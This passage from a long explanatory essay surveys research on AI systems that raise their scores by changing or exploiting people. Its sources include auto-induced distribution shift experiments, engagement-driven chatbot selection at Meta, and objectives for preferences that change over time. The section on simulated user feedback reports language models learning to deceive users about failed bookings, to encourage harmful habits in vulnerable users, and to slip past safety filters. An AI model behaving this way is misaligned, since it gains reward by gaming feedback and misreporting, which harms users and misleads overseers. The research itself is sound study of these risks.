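| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that keeps cooperating gets 0 per round, while one that keeps defecting gets −0.5. But the training objective counts only the current reward, so a myopic learner should defect, and it passes the test by doing so. Cooperation stands for any action that gives up reward now to reach a more rewarding situation later, such as giving viewers tastes that are easier to satisfy.

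With a simple learning algorithm, the learner almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's objective was still myopic and the reward was the same, but learners now often cooperated, especially with large populations and short intervals. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the learner only had to predict two numbers. A bad prediction of one number made the other easier to predict at the next step, and learners under population-based training often made such bad predictions.

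Cooperation arises partly because the procedure compares learners after several steps. By then, those that have been cooperating are receiving the benefits and tend to score higher, so the procedure copies them. To check this, the researchers replaced the copying step with a second learning algorithm that maximised the reward summed over each interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

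Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because present and past cooperation are correlated, so a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step and gets a better reward as a result. In their example, five learners all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector gets the highest reward for one step, and the procedure copies it. At the next step, the defector gets the lowest reward because its earlier defection now lowers its reward.

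The same correlation can mislead a learner even without outer selection. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. If the learner's previous choice were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner usually repeats itself, so it mostly sees the reward for defecting after it has defected, which is −0.5, and for cooperating after it has cooperated, which is 0, so cooperating can look better. In 10 of 30 runs it went on cooperating most of the time, but only when the researchers gave it an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

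The population-based result is therefore the more important one. It shows that a developer who changes only how training selects among systems, and not the objective, can get a system that invests in its own future inputs. The learners were tiny, with a single adjustable number in the main test, and the researchers designed the tests to make any exposed incentive clearly visible. The tests can't show how often this happens in large systems, where many other pressures compete. Independent replications also seem to be lacking, although the mechanism is so simple that a failure to reproduce the basic result would be surprising.

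### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training on a simulated news recommender. At each step, the simulator draws a user from one of ten types, the recommender puts one of ten kinds of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. When a user sees a kind of article, that user's type becomes more interested in it. Users who like the top article also become more likely to come back, so the audience shifts towards types that the recommender already serves well.

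The recommender learned only to predict clicks, and an outer procedure, population-based training, selected for accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 runs, the outer procedure made the recommenders more accurate and helped them become accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type, which is easier to predict than a mixed one.

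Better recommenders might change their users more simply because they are better, so the researchers compared systems at equal accuracy. Population-based training was still associated with more change in users above about 60% accuracy, but with less change below that level, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the shift. A large caveat is that Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulator and call it "an extremely crude representation of reality". The pattern also held only when the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests. The experiment supports the claim that selection can speed up a shift that is already possible, but it provides little evidence about how large such shifts are on real platforms.

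### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners train in parallel on separate copies of the environment and swap copies at every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner takes its place, so cooperating no longer raises its score relative to the others. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

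In both unit tests, swapping brought cooperation and its equivalent close to the levels without outer selection. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run. Swapping worked less well with ten learners and selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in the news simulation. It made no clear difference to how fast or how far users changed under population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no outer selection. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the audience become increasingly different from each other. A recommender that moves to an audience shaped by nineteen others may need to behave quite differently from the one it replaces. Real groups of people would also differ from the start, and people in different groups talk to each other, whereas the method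 assumes that one copy doesn't affect another.

Context swapping has a drawback even when it works, because it prevents exploitation by making a system ignore its effects on people. Suppose developers trained helping planners by rotating them among towns, so that each planner left before people had adjusted to its generosity. Guaranteed help would look best again, and the planners would learn the policy worth 5. Swapping stops a system from benefiting from any of its effects on people, including getting more of them to prepare, so developers need to decide first which effects the system should take into account.

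### From stable policies to optimal ones

In performative reinforcement learning, a deployed policy can change both the rewards and the chances of moving from one situation to another. Chen and Huang (2025) report in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that earlier algorithms in this field aimed only at stable policies, mostly by repeated retraining. Their algorithm instead seeks the optimal policy by making small changes to the current one, comparing the scores that result once the environment has responded, and moving in the direction that improves them. They prove that it gets close to the optimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, and say it is the first method with such a guarantee.

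The guarantee holds only if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and every situation comes up often enough. The algorithm also adds a reward for randomness in the policy, and this reward must be large compared with the environment's response. The algorithm therefore finds the optimum for the score plus this reward, which may differ from the optimum for the score alone.

The helping example violates the smoothness condition, and as a result small experiments miss the better policy. When the probability of help, $q$, is above 0.7, nobody prepares and the total is $4 + q$. If a planner starts with certain help and tries 95%, the total falls from 5 to 4.95, so less help will look worse. The planner therefore stays at certain help, even though it measures people's responses correctly. To find the better policy, it would have to cut the probability of help by almost a third and wait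 long enough for people to notice. Such a trial can do harm, because some people would go without help they had counted on.

Mandal studies what a system can achieve when people may respond abruptly, which is a more realistic assumption for strategic behaviour. The system uses a mixture, drawing one of several policies at random at the start of each episode. A mixture is locally stable if no small change looks better, given the situations that its policies already lead to. Mandal proves that a simple algorithm approaches local stability however the environment responds, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. A mixture is globally stable if no large change looks better either. This isn't always attainable, and Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture falls short by a clear margin.

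If there is a limit $\epsilon_P$ on how much a policy can alter the chances of moving between situations, Mandal's method comes within a fixed distance of global stability. The bound on that distance is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets the horizon by counting a reward $t$ steps ahead at $\gamma^t$ of its value. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by 1,100, while the largest possible total reward grows only tenfold. The true gap may grow more slowly, but Mandal also proves that some gap is unavoidable when the system learns only from the episodes it runs. Long horizons thus make the problem harder for a system that learns while its environment responds.

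A stable policy is not necessarily a good one. Mandal still defines stability by evaluating each alternative in the environment that the deployed policy produced, so certain help counts as perfectly stable, both locally and globally.

### Language models trained on live feedback

In 2020, myopic learners were trained inside an outer loop that selects for longer-run results mainly in laboratory experiments. Companies now develop some chatbots in a similar way, though people run much of the outer loop.

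The hearts experiment at Meta shows what can happen when feedback covers a single reply. The two models that Han and colleagues trained for hearts said "bye" more often than the model without that reward, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Replies that closed the conversation scored well, even if a question would have led to something more useful. Across ten earlier models, Han and colleagues' predicted scores on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests, but they warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to model.

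A company can still select for those signals by testing finished models on users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reinforcement learning was myopic, in that it optimised only the final reply to a fixed conversation history, mainly for a score that predicts the preferences of trained annotators. Meta also used predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes, but only to help choose examples for an earlier stage of training.

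Meta ran a longer loop around this. It randomly assigned users to the new model or the current one and compared their engagement over a week. It then collected conversations with the deployed model and used them to train the next. Meta went through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch, and seven of those eight raised engagement. The largest gain in the amount of engagement among active users was 19.4%. Meta also switched to a different reinforcement learning method because it produced more engagement in these tests, so the results influenced the training procedure as well as the choice of model.

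This resembles the arrangement that failed the unit tests. Users stay with one version during the test, so a model that gets someone into the habit of chatting on Monday is credited with their chats on Friday, even though its own training covered only the next reply. The pressure is probably much weaker than in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, where failures were most common with large populations and frequent selection. Meta compared few models, and staff also screened them for safety and quality. The results of Nie and colleagues can't show whether engagement rose because the replies were better or because users' habits changed, since either would raise the weekly figures.

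Removing the outer loop would create a different risk, because errors in the reward model could go unnoticed. Meta's twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from user traffic, according to the company's own reward model, while successful versions usually won 50% to 65%. But in a week-long test with real users, the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%, which showed that the reward model had overrated the new replies. Meta then treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign, and the next three versions raised engagement again.

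## Raising the score by changing the person

A system trained to take future scores into account can score well by giving people more of what they want, or by changing what they want to something easier to provide, as Alice's assistant did when it soothed her worries about food. Whether training rewards such a change depends on whether the developer uses Alice's judgment from before the change, after it, or at each moment along the way.

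### Preferences that can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

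$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of situations, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about the person that affects how they judge the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each combination of next situation and next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that someone in state $\theta$ would give to a step.

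A person in one state can therefore judge what happens to them in another. A calm person may have firm views about how others should treat her during a panic attack, and those views may conflict with what she asks for at the time. An instruction to maximise reward is incomplete until the developer decides which cognitive state, $\theta$, to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every cognitive state the person could reach. A developer can include $\theta$ in the description of the situation, which lets standard algorithms run, but must still choose which state's scores to use.

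### Scoring Bob moment by moment

Bob has a natural cognitive state and an influenced one, in which he believes in conspiracy theories. In the natural state, he gives a system +10 for leaving him alone and −100 for showing him a conspiracy theory. In the influenced state, he gives it −100 for leaving him alone and +100 for showing him one. Showing him a conspiracy theory puts him in the influenced state for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to the natural one.

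Suppose the developer scores each step by how Bob feels at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Leaving natural Bob alone for $H$ steps gives a total score of $10H$. Influencing him at every step gives $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later one, for a total of $100(H-2)$.

| Horizon in steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always influence Bob |
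|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first loss works like an investment, which pays off once the horizon reaches three steps.

A defender of real-time scoring could accept this result and argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more satisfaction as a believer than he loses in becoming one, so perhaps the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument needs two contested assumptions, that satisfaction adds up over time and that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale. The second matters a great deal because the ratings alone don't determine the exchange rate between the two Bobs' points. If a point from influenced Bob were worth only a tenth of a point from natural Bob, always influencing him would total $10H - 110$, which is below $10H$ at every horizon.

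Natural Bob could also object that −100 is too mild a penalty for a conversion that lasts the rest of his life, and should grow with the horizon. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his beliefs, and natural Bob could respond in turn, with no natural end to the process. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

Carroll and colleagues generalise Bob's example to problems with two cognitive states in which the system can move a person from one to the other but never back. They prove that if the long-run average score after the move is higher than the best available without it, real-time scoring favours the move once the horizon is long enough.

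Lengthening the horizon can also remove an incentive to influence the person. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive.

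Developers can accidentally lengthen the horizon by retraining a system, as well as by selecting among finished ones. A recommender might choose one item at a time, always picking the one predicted to keep the user with the service longest. If the developer keeps retraining the predictions on fresh data, and they are accurate enough, the procedure amounts to reinforcement learning on long-run retention. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest that such a recommender's effective horizon is the longest horizon of any measure it optimises. They add that such predictions are hard to make accurately, and that real audiences also change for other reasons.

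### Scoring by who someone used to be

An obvious remedy is to record Bob's preferences before the system has touched them and score every later step by those. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial reward:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone at every horizon. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer records his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him more of them. If he later loses those beliefs, the system will try to restore them, because it still uses the old scores rather than the −100 he would now give. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more ordinary example is Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If he approves of his unhealthy thought patterns at that point, the chatbot will encourage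 them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Updating the record periodically may not help, because the system will have kept Bob in his influenced state until the next update, and he will then sincerely ask to stay there.

Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that a system will leave those preferences unchanged. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. The best policy by his initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there. This changes his preferences, and he rates his new life −10 at every step.

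### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts. Each has some intuitive appeal, and most resemble an objective that researchers or companies already use.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Always influences him, from three steps on | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
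| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Always influences him, even over one step | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves natural Bob alone but keeps influenced Bob as he is | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't aim higher than natural development, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
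| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with a ban on altering natural development | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves natural Bob alone but keeps influencing influenced Bob | Clickbait, and weaker performance |
| Privileged reward | That of one state the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Someone must know the right state |
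| ParetoUD | That of every state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Any one state can block an action |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to raise its score by changing the person. Even with a horizon of one step, an influenced Bob would give the influence +100, while a natural Bob would give inaction only +10, so influencing him scores higher. Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A model can win such a comparison by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving something out. Real training methods match these objectives only loosely, though. The match depends on simplifying assumptions, and the same chatbot training also resembles the myopic objective.

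ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy $\pi$ has if it does at least as well as inaction according to every cognitive state the person could reach:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score, averaged over random outcomes, that someone in state $\theta$ would give to policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of never acting. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for some states without being made worse for others. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But such agreement is rare in the other examples, and without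 it the system can't act.

Carroll and colleagues find that every objective either permits influence that seems objectionable in at least one example or is too cautious to be of much use. Some objectives are still worse than others. Across the five main examples, the researchers marked no policy produced by ParetoUD or the constrained objective as undesirable. The constrained objective achieved this by choosing the default action in all five, and ParetoUD did so in four. That may be reasonable where bad influence would do serious harm and inaction would do little harm, but a company would struggle to sell an assistant that does nothing.

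These are toy problems with invented scores, and they show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. The analysis also assumes that the developer knows every cognitive state and how each action changes it. Real developers know much less, so their task is harder.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models learn to exploit the people who rate them. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by a second language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated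 sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

The conversations came from four settings, and in each the researchers gave the simulated users a weakness that a model could exploit.

| Setting | Weakness in the feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Users liked encouragement to continue a harmful habit | To encourage the habit and leave out its costs |
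| Help with bookings | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, change the subject or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky | Users who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave later replies higher ratings | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because the training method could only reinforce variations that the model happened to produce. They found the same pattern in Google's open Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

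Because few people would reward a chatbot for supporting a habit they want to break, Williams and colleagues gave most simulated users in the therapy-style setting sound judgment and made only a minority vulnerable. The model saw a short background note on each user, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users, which is one reason to audit subgroups separately.

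The background notes could have made the task too easy by pointing out who was gullible, so the researchers ran further tests in which they removed the notes or replaced the hint with an irrelevant one. Half the users in these tests were vulnerable. When favourite colour was the only clue, the model learned that users who liked red were vulnerable and those who liked blue were not. It also learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

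### Exploiting feedback or changing the person?

In most of these settings, the model didn't change what the user wanted. The traveller who hears that a booking went through still wants a real ticket. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour feedback gaming because the model exploits a flaw in how users give ratings. They avoid the word "tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. The risky-advice setting comes closest to Bob's case, since the model's advice changes what the user does, which raises the later ratings.

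The model also trained on conversations of only one or two turns. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The experiments are good evidence that a language model can find and exploit weaknesses in approval, but they provide little evidence about whether one would learn to change somebody's preferences slowly over weeks.

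Another limitation is that the simulated users were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and a risky choice reliably led to a good experience. Williams and colleagues accept this but argue that it matters less than it seems, because the 2% result requires only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. That seems a fair reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Milder forms have since appeared with real users, such as the needless goodbyes in Meta's hearts experiment and the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update, though neither episode is evidence that a model singled out vulnerable people.

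### Attempts to train the behaviour away

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy-style setting, this did little to make the model safer, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was. The tests were poor detectors anyway, since training on exploitable feedback often left the scores unchanged. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

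The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including a detailed set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users may be less likely to notice this, since a traveller would soon discover a missing ticket but might never suspect manipulation if the chatbot had raised doubts about the weather in New York.

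The filter missed much of the subtle steering in the booking and advice conversations. It caught most of the harmful examples in the therapy-style and political conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed, which contained the pattern users were rewarding.

Asking the model to reason before replying didn't help much either. In its private reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. Such written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate. But the result does suggest that developers can't rely on reasoning to stop the model from doing what training has rewarded.

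### Education, therapy and legitimate change

Teachers and therapists also change what people want, often on purpose. A pupil who finds reading a chore may come to love it, and a patient may lose the urge to check the front door ten times a night. Changing preferences is therefore not always harmful, and treating it as if it were would rule out building AI tutors. Carroll and colleagues agree, and note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build such systems.

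The paper develops this problem with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores a nudge at +100, even one given while she was tired. Her case has the same scores and mathematical structure as Bob's, so no rule that uses only the scores and the transitions can treat the two differently. Yet many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the system that converted Bob.

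One could reply that the description leaves out important facts, such as whether the system told the truth. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that developers could ever fix them all. The reply still seems useful because it shifts attention from the person's final preferences to how they formed. Diana can check whether exercise makes her feel better, whereas Bob's new beliefs may lead him to distrust anyone who could correct him. Turning that difference into a general test has proved difficult.

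The easiest test to apply is whether the person approves of the change afterwards, but it is also the weakest. Bob, Diana and Alice would all pass it, because successful manipulation produces approval just as successful teaching does. Ruan (2026) makes the same point about economics in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. Economists often infer people's welfare from their choices, but those choices aren't always independent evidence of welfare, since a system can satisfy wants it helped create.

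Consent in advance works better when someone has asked for the change, as Alice did when she asked for help eating healthily. But it gives the wrong answer when people can't yet see the value of what they would learn, and if Bob has already been influenced, it holds him to beliefs he might otherwise have outgrown.

Another approach is to compare the change with how the person would have developed without the system. This protects Bob, but it also rules out a tutor who helps a pupil progress faster than she would have alone. The comparison can also be hard to define, because a recommender has to put something at the top of the page and no choice is obviously neutral.

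ParetoUD is based on unanimity among a person's possible selves, so it doesn't have to favour one of them. Its weakness is that it includes every cognitive state the system could bring about. A version of Bob that only manipulation could produce can therefore veto help that every other version would welcome. Tired Diana can veto the trainer in the same way.

Some philosophers would instead rely on the judgment of an idealised version of the person. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This would probably distinguish Bob from Diana, since a better-informed Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories. But developers can't collect ratings from an idealised person, so they would have to guess what that person would say, and their guess would replace the real person's judgment.

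Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose judging a system by whether people keep their long-term agency, roughly the ability to foresee the results of their actions and to change the world accordingly. They want developers to treat agency as a separate goal, because a system that aims only to fulfil people's intentions can do so by reshaping those intentions. In their simulations, people's choices narrowed even when the AI system was truthful and put no pressure on them. Their standard gives a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently, because false beliefs make Bob worse at predicting what his actions will do, while Diana has no such loss.

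A simple count of a person's remaining options would treat commitment as a loss, since someone who trains for ten years as a violinist gives up many other futures. Mitelut and colleagues suggest hard limits on a system's influence over values, but these would restrict a good tutor too. They also expect AI systems to increasingly replace people in assessing agency, which would create another number for training to inflate. Ruan favours a related standard, a system's contribution to people's lasting capabilities, but deliberately gives no equations for it, so developers can't yet train on it.

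Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people score the changes themselves. Bob might say in advance that he doesn't mind a system changing his taste in music but objects to it changing his beliefs about politics, and Diana might welcome nudges in general. Their formalism cannot directly express such views, though they think an extended version could. But these views can change too, and a system that can alter Bob's beliefs can probably alter his view of how he acquired them. A developer could guard against that by recording Bob's views before he first uses the system, but would then hold him to those views even if he later had good reason to change them.

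## Raising the score by changing what people report

Alice's assistant raised its score by changing what she wanted. A score can also rise or fall when people change only their answers, or when different people answer. These effects become more likely once something depends on the score, because the people who answer and the people who ask then have a stake in the result.

### Recipients who understate their well-being

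Suppose a government gives the most money to the regions with the lowest average life satisfaction. Residents who want the money have a reason to answer 4 when they would otherwise answer 6. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The use of happiness research for public policy*, expect people to respond this way. Misreporting is easy, and they think it would be difficult to design a survey that gives people a reason to be honest.

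They describe a similar problem with compensation for accidents. Many people adapt to their injuries. In one study they cite, average life satisfaction fell after a moderate disability but almost recovered within two years. It didn't recover fully after a severe disability. A court that wanted to maximise happiness might therefore pay less to people who adapt quickly, which would give victims a reason to say they are adapting slowly.

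People can also misreport for political reasons. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, suggest that a left-wing voter under a right-wing government may report being less happy than she is, and that the government's supporters may do the opposite. The net effect could raise or lower the average.

These predictions are theoretical, and neither paper measures how often people misreport. People have little selfish reason to lie in a large survey, because one answer barely changes the average for a whole region. They have a much stronger reason when a system responds to each person's answer, as a planner that helps individuals would.

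When people understate their well-being, the measure falls, so a system trained to raise it over a long horizon may learn to discourage understatement. It could stop helping people who report low scores, or reward people who report high ones, like a shop that offers a voucher for a five-star review. Either policy would raise the scores while directing help away from those who need it most.

### Providers who choose whom to ask

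Suppose 80 users of a service rate their well-being at 7 out of 10 and 20 rate it at 2. The average is 6.0. If the 20 leave, the average rises to 7.0 even though nobody is better off.

| What happens | Scores received | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 80 at 7, 20 at 2 | 6.0 | 600 |
| The service helps the 20 reach 4 | 80 at 7, 20 at 4 | 6.4 | 640 |
| Half of the 20 ignore the survey | 80 at 7, 10 at 2 | 6.4 | 580 |
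| The 20 leave | 80 at 7 | 7.0 | 560 |

The average rises at least as much when half of the 20 unhappiest users ignore the survey as when all 20 scores double. To reach an average of 7.0 by helping these users, the service would have to raise all 20 to 7. If the service were scored on the total instead of the average, its score would fall when users left, but it could raise its score by recruiting more people, however unhappy they were.

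If the provider knows which group the missing respondents belong to, it can count each of the ten remaining low answers twice and get back to 6.0. It can't do this once all 20 have left, because there are no low answers to count.

A system can raise its score by changing what gets reported without anyone having bad intentions. If it annoys its unhappiest users until they quit, the average improves, and training on that average will reinforce whatever drove them away. The timing of a question also affects who answers it. Kuaishou's questionnaire, for example, never reaches people who swipe away from a video almost at once.

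Frey and Gallus list ways a government could raise a national happiness index without making anyone happier. It could leave out prisoners, include tourists, or follow up only with the non-respondents it expects to be happy. It could also discard unwelcome answers as outliers or switch to an index that gives a higher score.

The best evidence that governments do this comes from economic statistics. Frey and Stutzer describe how the British government in the 1980s switched its headline unemployment figure from people registered as unemployed to people claiming benefits. Each later restriction on access to benefits automatically lowered the official rate, even if it made some unemployed people worse off. Critics pointed out that all but one of the changes in benefit coverage had pushed the figure down.

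### Differences in how people use a scale

Two equally contented people may answer 6 and 8 because they use the scale differently. If a planner helps those with the lowest scores, it will favour people who habitually answer low. If it maximises the total, it will favour people whose answers rise more for the same benefit. Suppose the same improvement would move Ann's answer from 3 to 7, because she uses the whole scale, and Ben's from 5 to 7, because he avoids the extremes. If the planner can help only one of them, it will choose Ann, though both would benefit equally.

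People can also change how they use a scale. Someone with a chronic illness might rate her health at 4 after the diagnosis and at 6 two years later. She may feel better, or she may have started comparing herself with other patients. Researchers call the second kind of change scale recalibration, and it can raise her rating even if she feels no better. An assistant could cause it by telling users how badly other people are doing just before asking for a rating.

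Developers who use simulated respondents may miss some of this variation. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people with "digital twins", AI models set up to answer as particular individuals. Both groups gave similar average ratings for the fairness of demographic targeting, but the twins' answers clustered around the mean, while people were more likely to use the whole scale. A developer who tested a service on such twins might get the average right but overlook the 20 users at 2.

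### The debate over well-being as a goal of government

Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Happy Choice* that governments should aim to raise well-being, preferably measured by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. They want policy to rest on citizens' own evaluations, and they think the easiest gains now lie in mental health and social relationships.

Frijters and colleagues respond to doubts about measurement by arguing that it "does not need to be perfect to be useful". They point to the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health services use to compare treatments. Researchers challenged and improved the early versions over decades, and British government departments now have agreements on how much a QALY is worth. Frijters and colleagues want to extend the idea from health to the whole of life with a well-being-adjusted life year (WELLBY).

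The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a good precedent for improving an imperfect measure, but it is less useful for understanding incentives. Early QALYs relied on surveys in which people judged hypothetical states of health, so they had little to gain by lying. People may have more to gain by lying about their own satisfaction when they report it to an authority that will act on it.

In an invited reply, the economists Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and Kimball support collecting the data but think self-reports aren't yet ready to compete with traditional economic indicators. One of their main concerns is that a single question doesn't cover everything people care about. In earlier research with hypothetical choices, people were more likely to choose a higher-income option than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied. The survey measures therefore seem to give material consumption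 too little weight, while traditional indicators probably give it too much.

Kimball's post *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* includes a passage, cut from the reply, on how such a measure could fail even with honest citizens and a well-intentioned government. If people's ratings give too little weight to the future or to people abroad, a government that maximises the ratings may spend too little on education and foreign aid. As these neglected goods shrink, the ratings become a worse guide to what people value. By the passage's standard, a measure is a safe target only if it cannot rise while overall well-being falls. Average well-being among a service's remaining users fails this test, because the service can raise the average by making its unhappiest users miserable enough to leave. Benjamin and colleagues see promise in combining many questions into one index, though researchers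 still have to work out how.

Frey and Stutzer object to maximising any happiness index. They would use happiness research to compare institutions and inform voters, who would then decide what governments should pursue. They find, for example, that people in Swiss cantons with stronger rights to vote directly on laws report higher satisfaction. To limit manipulation, they suggest having an independent agency, modelled on an independent central bank, collect the data and keeping surveys separate from specific policy decisions. They admit that nobody has yet tested how well such safeguards work. In a later paper, *Happiness and Public Policy* (2019), Stutzer again rejects maximising an aggregate score, partly because doing so ignores the incentives of officials and citizens.

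Governments also manipulate figures for debt, inflation and unemployment, so the argument counts against relying on any single target. Frey and Gallus think a happiness index is easier to distort because it rests entirely on subjective answers, which can't be checked against observable facts. They recommend using many indicators, which are harder to manipulate all at once.

These economists all see value in measuring well-being, but they disagree about how much should depend on the result. Frey and Stutzer see no reason to expect strategic answers as long as a survey isn't tied to a specific policy goal. Training a system on ratings removes that protection, because the system's behaviour then depends on the answers.

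### Users who train their recommender

On a platform that personalises its content, a click also affects what the user sees next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people take this into account. In their model, $Z_t$ is the item recommended at step $t$, $B_t$ is how the user responds, and $U$ is the user's payoff. A naive user picks whatever response gives the highest payoff now. A strategic user picks a way of responding that maximises

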